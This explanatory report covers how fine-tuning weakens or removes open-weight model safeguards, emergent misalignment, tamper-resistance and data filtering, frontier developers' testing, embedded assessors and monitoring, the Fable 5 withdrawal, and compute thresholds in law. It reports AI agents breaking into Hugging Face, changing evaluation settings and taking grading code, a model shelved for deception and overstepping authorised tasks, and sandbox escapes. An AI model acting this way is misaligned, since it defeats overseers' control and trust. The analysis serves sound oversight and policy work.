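Some attackers don't need to fine-tune a model. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Other attackers can avoid paying for fine-tuning by downloading a model that someone else has already modified and put online. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

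### How safeguards weaken by accident

A hospital that fine-tunes a model on medical notes may weaken its refusals without meaning to. The most systematic evidence comes from *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights against nine kinds of tampering, including fine-tuning on harmless data. For each combination of model and tampering method, it tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result from those that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. Software graded each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

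Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 on this scale after benign fine-tuning, compared with 0.85 after malicious tampering. The testers picked the worst of 40 settings, so 0.35 reflects an unlucky choice of settings rather than the usual result. Even so, benign fine-tuning made models more harmful without noticeably reducing their abilities, so a developer who checks only whether the tuned model does its job would miss the change.

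*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects several explanations for why further training can weaken a model's safety. Safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, so a small shift at the start can turn a refusal into compliance. It also depends on a small fraction of the weights. And models tend to revert towards what they learned in their much longer original training. The choice of training data matters too. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers picked harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in the model's internal activity. Training on these examples weakened safety, even though a person reading them would see nothing wrong.

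### How safeguards fail on purpose

Deliberate tampering worked on all 21 models that Hossain and colleagues tested, including five whose makers had added special defences. The worst result for each model was above 0.74. Low-rank fine-tuning on harmful data was about as effective as full fine-tuning, with averages of 0.81 and 0.82, so an attacker loses almost nothing by choosing the method that needs less compute. In smaller trials, a 32-billion-weight Qwen model and a 70-billion-weight Llama model were about as easy to tamper with as the small ones.

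A model that no longer refuses isn't always useful to a criminal. When the testers dropped their limit on lost ability, some attacks produced models that complied with every request but performed poorly. One version of Qwen3-8B fell from 59 to 18 per cent on the general test. Studies that count only refusals can therefore overstate the danger. But the results with the limit in place show that attackers can avoid this damage.

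Safeguards still stop people who don't try to remove them. Bengio and colleagues expect that many users will lack the skill or incentive to do so, and worry mainly about highly motivated actors. They warn that these actors may also study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

Customers can modify some closed models too, because some developers sell fine-tuning as a service. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, listed versions of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3 Haiku that customers could fine-tune. A company offering this service can screen the training data, test the result and close the account, so Gomes goes too far in concluding that restricting open weights would leave the more fundamental vulnerability untouched. But attackers can get past the screening by disguising harmful data so that each example looks innocent.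 Toh and Jain argue that a closed provider can at least detect and revoke such a model afterwards, though detection isn't guaranteed.

### When narrow training changes behaviour widely

Fine-tuning can also affect behaviour unrelated to the training data. Betley and colleagues showed that models fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this from the loss of refusals. A model without refusals helps people who ask for something harmful, whereas an emergently misaligned one may give hostile or deceptive answers to innocent questions.

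*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised the share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent and lowered the model's score on a separate honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. When the researchers adjusted the model's internal activity towards honesty while it was answering, its honesty score recovered fully, but more than a fifth of its answers were still misaligned.

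In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), narrow fine-tuning produced misaligned answers 27.7 per cent of the time, across three training runs and 2,100 answers. When the researchers repeated the training while blocking one pattern in the model's internal activity, the rate fell to zero. Blocking a random pattern of the same size left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding the original pattern to a model without the narrow training made that model misaligned too. This suggests that the fine-tuning switches on a character the model had already learned, rather than teaching it a new one.

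Researchers disagree about how robustly narrow training produces misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports the effect across model families and sizes, even with adapters of rank 1, the smallest possible. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced the effect, but found it brittle. A few good examples seemed to cure the models almost at once, though much of this came from differences in the length of the answers. With the lengths evened out, the models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour. Both findings are consistent with a real effect that depends heavily on details of the data. Anyone who modifies a model may therefore get quite different behaviour from two similar datasets.

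Testers may be able to predict where a fine-tuned model will be misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment after narrow fine-tuning was broad but uneven across test questions. A model's internal activity on those questions before the fine-tuning helped to predict its scores on them afterwards. If this works for other models, testers could use the base model to choose which questions to ask its derivatives.

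Inspecting the data is less reliable. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted habits that models pick up when fine-tuned on another model's answers. These included confusion about the date and blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario. For some small sets of prompts, removing the prompts from the training data didn't get rid of these habits, but replacing their answers with a different model's did. A developer who has cleaned a dataset still has to test the model trained on it.

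### Training a model to resist tampering

Some developers try to train safeguards that fine-tuning can't easily undo, and they often report that these withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning. According to Casper and colleagues, outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most. The difference probably arises because inventors tend to test a defence against the attacks it was designed for, while outsiders look for any attack that works.

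Hossain and colleagues built seven defences into each of three models and attacked all 21 resulting models. No defence withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. On the two chat models, four of the seven left the harmfulness score within 0.04 of the undefended model's. TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks, reduced the average harmfulness score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 but did not reduce it for the other two models. A version published by TAR's inventors lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but the model's score on a test of general ability fell from about 45 to 18 per cent before any attack.

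The defences did better against weak attacks. Hossain and colleagues limited one attack to 64 steps on data that was only 2 per cent harmful, and tuned a defence called Booster against it. Harmfulness then fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama model. Such training could help a company whose dataset contains a few harmful examples, but it wouldn't stop someone who wants to remove the safeguards.

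"Unlearning" methods try to delete hazardous knowledge from a finished model, but Tse and colleagues note that they tend to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has brought it back. Encryption that lets a model run only with permission might be harder to defeat, but nobody has demonstrated it on a frontier-sized model. Few developers use any of these methods. The Future of Life Institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards on the open-weight models of seven developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek.

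### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

One way to keep a model from revealing dangerous information is to remove that information from its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They used a list of keywords to flag documents that might relate to biological weapons, about 8 per cent of the total. One version of the filter removed every flagged document. Another used a small classifier in the final phase of training to restore those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the training compute.

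The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a harmless proxy for knowledge about biological weapons, and the researchers saw no loss of ability elsewhere. The models also substantially resisted attempts to add that knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as defences added after training could withstand.

Ten thousand steps would cost about $30. By the same rule of thumb as before, they take 6 × 6.9 billion weights × 300 million tokens, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is less than nine hours on one chip. Casper and colleagues, several of whom worked on *Deep Ignorance*, also estimate that such an attack might cost only tens of dollars. Finding 300 million tokens of suitable text may be harder than paying for the compute, and Casper and colleagues are unsure how much of an obstacle it is.

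A study of protein models, which learn from protein sequences rather than ordinary text, supports this more cautious reading. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights. The models became worse at predicting properties of viral proteins, especially those of viruses that infect humans, but largely kept their other abilities. Fine-tuning on the missing virus families restored the lost performance. This cost more for larger models, but only about $80 for the largest. Developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing a model's weights, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

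Filtering also fails when someone or a search tool supplies the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use hazardous material supplied this way. Circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful topics, helped against this. But no combination of defences they tested withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents. Lacking the knowledge may still handicap a model, since human experts search the web for answers in their field better than novices do. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

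Results also depend on what developers filter and how. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI's tampering evaluation of gpt-oss found one implementation of filtering ineffective. It is hard to tell why, because developers rarely publish how much they removed. Filtering seems to work best for whole fields of science and poorly for general tendencies such as toxicity. It is unclear whether it can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Thinking Machines Lab, which develops open-weight models, calls curating training data "an active research question rather than an established solution" in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026).

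### Which results carry over to a derivative

Toh and Jain's conclusion that the evaluation of a base model doesn't transfer to its derivatives is right about refusals but too sweeping about abilities. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier research that found fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and mostly puts a thin "wrapper" around them. If a base model can write working exploits, testers should assume that its derivatives can too, unless careless tuning has damaged them.

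A finding that a model *can't* do something dangerous is weaker evidence. Casper and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on a few examples and giving a model more time to reason can raise its abilities well above what standard tests show. The finding still holds for a modified model only if the testers tried hard to bring the ability out, by fine-tuning the model and giving it tools and documents, and only if attackers spend no more effort than the testers did.

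| Result for the base model | Does it hold for a derivative? | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| It refuses harmful requests | No | Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and deliberate fine-tuning can remove them |
| Its filters block misuse | Only if whoever runs the derivative keeps them | The filters are separate software |
| It behaves honestly and without hostility | Not reliably | Narrow fine-tuning can change behaviour in unrelated areas |
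| It can carry out a dangerous task | Usually | Heavy or careless fine-tuning may damage its abilities |
| It can't carry out a dangerous task, even after tampering | Up to the effort the testers made | More data, better methods or better tools |
| It lacks hazardous knowledge | Until someone supplies it | Fine-tuning on the missing material, or documents in the prompt |

Someone who tunes a model for ordinary use can therefore rely on the base model's tests for much of what the tuned model can do, but has to repeat the tests of refusals and behaviour. Running the same questions on the base model shows whether fine-tuning caused a fault or the base model already had it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* proposes a benchmark that makes this comparison for eight kinds of bad behaviour. It also includes models fine-tuned on similar but harmless data, and measures lost ability separately, so that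 testers don't mistake an incoherent model for a malicious one.

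## How are the few frontier developers tested and monitored?

Frontier developers test a closed model themselves, let selected outsiders test it, and often release it to a few customers first. They then monitor how people use it, and can correct or withdraw the model within about a day. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also began to let outside assessors work on their premises. These measures are possible because the developer controls the weights, and most of them are voluntary.

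### Tests against the developer's own thresholds

Frontier developers test their own models first. The leading developers publish safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that list dangerous capabilities and set a threshold for each. When a model reaches a threshold, the developer is supposed to strengthen its safeguards or delay the release. This step is expensive because thorough tests require specialists and a great deal of computing time. It also requires a known company that outsiders can hold to its own rules.

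It can be hard to tell whether a model has reached a threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds is an early warning about models that speed up AI research, since developers might then build new models faster than anyone can test them. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version, where its central estimate was a speedup of just below two times. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. The evaluation group METR, which read the private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of a catastrophe was low, but thought the models Anthropic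 had in mid-July might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

Internal tests can stop a release. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

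Giving up a launch a few weeks beforehand is expensive, so the decision is good evidence that OpenAI acts on at least some bad results. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision. Outsiders can't tell from this case how bad a result has to be before the company holds a model back.

### Outside testers before release

Developers can also give outside testers a model before releasing it, as OpenAI has done since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside groups examined whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive people, evade oversight, plan laboratory work or attack computer systems. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a similar assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol from July 2026. Apollo, which studies deception by AI models, looked for strategic deception and sabotage and compared the model with pre-release versions.

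Some outsiders instead test the safeguards by looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request that get past a model's defences. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK's AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours looking for jailbreaks before Claude Fable 5 launched in June. None found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities at once. In earlier work, Anthropic had shown government testers the scores its filters gave each request. A tester who sees these scores can tell whether a failed attempt came close, and can refine it instead of starting again.

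Outside testing needs a known company that can provide the model and usually some of the funding, often in the form of computing time. Developers have also had a lot of say over when outsiders test, what they examine and what they publish.

### What tests of a finished model miss

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model hub, while OpenAI was evaluating how well they could attack computer systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents, which were supposed to be isolated, communicated on an unapproved message board, and about 700 joined the attack. It seems they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them, more than to steal the answers. According to OpenAI's account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026), five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's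 research computers on 19 July, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

The damage came from a test, so filters on customers' requests and account bans could not have prevented it. Keeping the weights private didn't help either, because the agents could reach other computers from OpenAI's own machines. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that a company may use a model internally long before releasing it. The risk then depends partly on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use, and no test of the model alone can check those. Apollo sells no such tests to the public, but it wants more access to developers and has since received some.

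Models also increasingly suspect when they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports on Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. The newer model may be more restrained, or it may recognise more often that it is being tested. Anthropic says that the model's suspicion of being tested makes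 its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The 96 per cent figure doesn't settle the matter, because the model can consider that possibility without acting on it. It would help to know how often the model has the same suspicion during real work.

Developers have records that could help answer such questions, including transcripts of training runs and of their staff's use of the models. Outside testers have rarely seen these records.

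### Assessors inside the companies

In a trial of deeper access for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including their chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar promise.

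On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's access had begun. Anthropic gave six METR staff company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The company compares the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Its other evaluators have less access and fewer rights to publish.

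The first large result came three weeks later, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

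METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but it reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster, which is a fair reason, but the redactions were broad. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and describe what was missing. Readers therefore know the conclusion and roughly how much of the reasoning they can't see, but they have to trust METR for the rest.

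OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors. Apollo will investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares Goodfire's role to contract work.

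The terms differ a good deal, even between assessors at the same company:

| Assessor | Staff and time | What they can see | What the company can keep out of their reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Internal tools and data, and interviews with staff | Non-public information, but not the conclusions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved employees | Confidential information, and anything employees say that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently |
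| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and transcripts of earlier runs | Non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's conditions in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides every request for more access, but Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report without redactions. Transluce accepts no payment and says its access isn't "employee-like". Its staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the public won't learn what they find. The public could therefore miss a problem like the July break-in, which happened during development.

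Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can't demand a redaction from Apollo Research simply because a finding is unfavourable. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo says that an essential part of the agreement is its right to explain publicly how the conditions limited its work.

Critics say that OpenAI has delivered much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for these assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Von Arx has the stronger argument, because assessors who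 see only material the company has selected can check its claims but are unlikely to find a problem nobody has mentioned to them.

OpenAI had also stated in advance what it wanted assessors to examine. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company published four areas and seven principles in September, including time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could use, but it is harder to justify for a finding about the company's own conduct.

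### Staged access and monitoring of use

Even after a model passes its tests, its developer may not release it to everyone at once. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to members of Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for defensive cybersecurity. About 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through the programme by then, according to Fortune (2026).

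Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in one test Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows, which explains the caution about releasing it. OpenAI also reserves unrestricted access to its strongest cyber models for vetted researchers and partners. Staged access works only if the developer knows who its customers are and can turn others away, and it can't keep a capability scarce permanently. The open-weight GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits about five months after Mythos Preview, so defenders had roughly that long to repair their systems.

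After releasing a model, the developer monitors what people ask it to do. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how smaller AI models called classifiers check requests and answers during a conversation and block those that look dangerous. For Fable 5, a blocked request goes to a weaker model instead, and the user gets a notice. Staff and other software later look for patterns of misuse. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from clearly dangerous to clearly harmless, and can adjust how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards.

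Such monitoring requires the developer to see how people use the model and to keep records of that use. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and admits that this has real downsides with customers. Monitoring also misses some misuse, as the fraudulent accounts that led to Anthropic's distillation complaint show.

This caution also limits legitimate users. Anthropic still sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, so professional biologists can't yet use Fable for much of their work. Customers don't always know what a developer is blocking. At first, Anthropic didn't tell users that Fable 5 restricted help with building advanced AI models. Fortune reports that Anthropic apologised after complaints and made the restriction visible.

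The July break-in showed that developers need to monitor their own agents as well as their customers. According to METR, one of its staff members spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

### Correction and withdrawal: Fable 5 in June 2026

Three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order relied on export controls, which limit the goods and technologies that can go to foreigners. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in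 real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that day.

The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's open-weight series. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but its list of models is specific enough for others to check. The government has not set out its own evidence in comparable detail.

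Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extraordinarily strong. The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the shutdown as the first time a government had caused the suspension of general access to a model.

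Correcting or withdrawing a model requires control over the running version, and in this case that control was effective. One letter to one company was enough to withdraw a model from hundreds of millions of people, by Anthropic's figure, and all of them got the repaired version when it came back. But the order was meant only for foreigners and cut off Americans too, and it seems to have rested on weak evidence. Anthropic argues that the same standard would halt nearly every new release by any frontier developer, and says it supports government power to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent legal process.

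If the concern was the vulnerability code itself, the order also could not have achieved much, because anyone could have got the same demonstration from Kimi K2.7 while Fable 5 was offline.

### How much outsiders can rely on this

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an outside assessment deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely mostly on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-1 matched the best practice of January 2026, and the paper recommends it as a minimum for frontier AI. AAL-2, a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a review of the whole organisation. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither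 AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

Transluce's pilot looks closest to AAL-1, since it covers one part of OpenAI's work and OpenAI selects the material. METR's interviews at Anthropic and access to internal data partly meet AAL-2. Even at AAL-2, an auditor has to assume the company is honest to some degree. Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their models. They want findings to expire when the underlying assumptions no longer hold. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would benefit from more auditing, though the paper also recommends that an official body supervise the auditors.

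Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR acknowledges that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic can also revoke whatever authority it grants METR. The comparison with bank examiners fails on this last point, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners. The charge of closeness is weaker, because two months after Gyges wrote in September, METR published its doubts about the early-warning threshold and disclosed how much Anthropic had redacted, neither of which flattered the company.

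The June order is the only measure described here that a developer plainly could not refuse. The White House's framework for reviewing powerful models before release is voluntary, and in September more than 25 organisations were still asking the government to publish it, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

A closed model is easier to control than an open-weight one, but harder to check independently. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the models METR has evaluated, and marks the evaluations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships and those of DeepSeek's and Qwen's as having no company involvement. METR could download the DeepSeek and Qwen models, but for the most important questions about GPT or Claude, it has to ask the developer.

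## Which developers and models do the laws cover?

Most laws on dangerous general-purpose AI cover only the companies that train the largest models. People who modify open-weight models almost never have duties under the European Union's rules for such models or the frontier laws of three American states. Those laws set thresholds based on computing power, and fine-tuning uses very little. Some of the best open-weight base models have also stayed below the thresholds. China's rules can cover a small company with a fine-tuned chatbot, but only if it offers the chatbot to the public.

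### How a law can pick its targets

Lawmakers can't name every model in advance, so they need a test that developers can apply to their own models. The most common one is training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) justifies this test mainly by its convenience, since compute combines the number of weights and the amount of training data in one figure that a developer can easily estimate. The Commission concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, and may change its approach.

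Three thresholds matter most. The costs below assume the same chip speed and rental price as the $10 fine-tuning job worked out earlier, and exclude staff, data and failed runs.

| Training compute | What it triggers | Approximate chip rental |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | The EU's basic duties for general-purpose models | $240,000 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | The EU's extra duties for models with "systemic risk" | $24 million |
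| 10²⁶ FLOP | California's frontier law and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act | $240 million |

Few companies can spend $240 million on one model, so the highest threshold identifies a handful of developers with little dispute. It works less well for open models, whose developers often get similar results with less compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5, at 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would fall below the EU's upper threshold, and even GPT-5, whose figure is speculative, would fall below California's. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours to train, or roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. As training methods improve, increasingly capable models will fall below a fixed threshold.

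A revenue threshold is meant to pick out the companies that can afford to comply. It spares universities and hobbyists, and an auditor can check it. But a well-funded laboratory may have no sales. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a forum post about a House draft from June 2026, gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, the company of former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The post adds that the draft's lighter duties for smaller developers would apply to almost nobody, because nearly every company that trains the models it covers is already large. The revenue of a company that releases open models depends on what else it sells, so Alibaba earns plenty while a start-up that gives away an equally capable model may earn little.

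A rule could instead apply to any model with a particular dangerous capability. This would match the actual risk most closely, but someone would have to test each model to know whether the rule applies, which is hardly practical for 2,500 new repositories a day. Open-weight models would come into scope some months after closed ones if the rule set a fixed level of capability. They might never do so if it covered only the most advanced models of the moment, even though Kimi K3.1 Pro can now attack company networks about as well as Mythos 5 could in June.

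The last option is to regulate a service or a use, such as a public chatbot or a tool for medical diagnosis. Such a rule can cover a small company running somebody else's model, regardless of what the model cost to train. It doesn't cover people who use a model privately, and possibly not a developer that publishes weights but runs no service.

### The EU's two levels

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model by the range of tasks it can do. As a working rule, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. That much compute is typical for training a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data. The Commission raised the threshold after a public consultation because its original proposal was based partly on research models from universities and nonprofits.

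The rule has exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech, plays chess or predicts the weather doesn't count, even at 10²⁴ FLOP. The small embedding models that dominate Hugging Face's download ranking don't count either, because they don't generate text. Models trained on protein sequences are probably excluded too. Excluding embedding models adds little risk, but a specialised biological model could be more dangerous than many chatbots that do count.

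Duties fall on the "provider", the organisation that develops a model, or has it developed, and first makes it available in the EU under its own name. The European Commission treats offering a model for download as making it available, just like offering it through an API or app. The provider's home country doesn't matter, so a Chinese company that posts weights on a website open to Europeans is formally covered. Providers must document how they made the model, give companies that build on it the information they need, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

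The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has capabilities matching the most advanced models and therefore poses systemic risk, meaning a risk large enough to affect the whole EU market. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk despite the compute used, and the Commission decides.

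The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. This partly makes up for the threshold missing capable models like Kimi K2.5. But the Commission has to identify each model and justify designating it, and meanwhile people can download the weights.

### What the open-source exemption leaves in place

A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, write documentation for companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The reasoning is that publishing the model already gives outsiders much of the information the documents would contain.

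To qualify, a model must have a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. The provider may not charge for the model and must publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use. Many open-weight models don't qualify because their licences restrict how people may use them.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so the developer of an open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has the same duties as the developer of a closed one, including adversarial testing. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is above this threshold, because training its 405 billion weights on about 15.6 trillion tokens took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But the EU identifies systemic risk mainly by compute, so a capable open-weight model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP may need neither safety tests nor a representative in Europe whom the Commission could contact.

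Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they released before 2 August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 and the original DeepSeek-R1. Thousands of people will have built on those two models by then.

### One third of the original compute

Someone who changes a model that another party supplied (a "downstream modifier") could in principle also become a provider. The Commission presumes this happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

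Take a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, about the size of Meta's Llama 3 70B. By the usual rule of thumb, training took

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

and a third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. The small fine-tuning job worked out earlier used 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the threshold is 500,000 times higher. Someone who wanted to cross it would have to rent about $5 million worth of chip time instead of $10. Merging two models or compressing one takes almost no training compute and will practically never count.

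Modifiers who cross the threshold only have to document their own changes and the new training data. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

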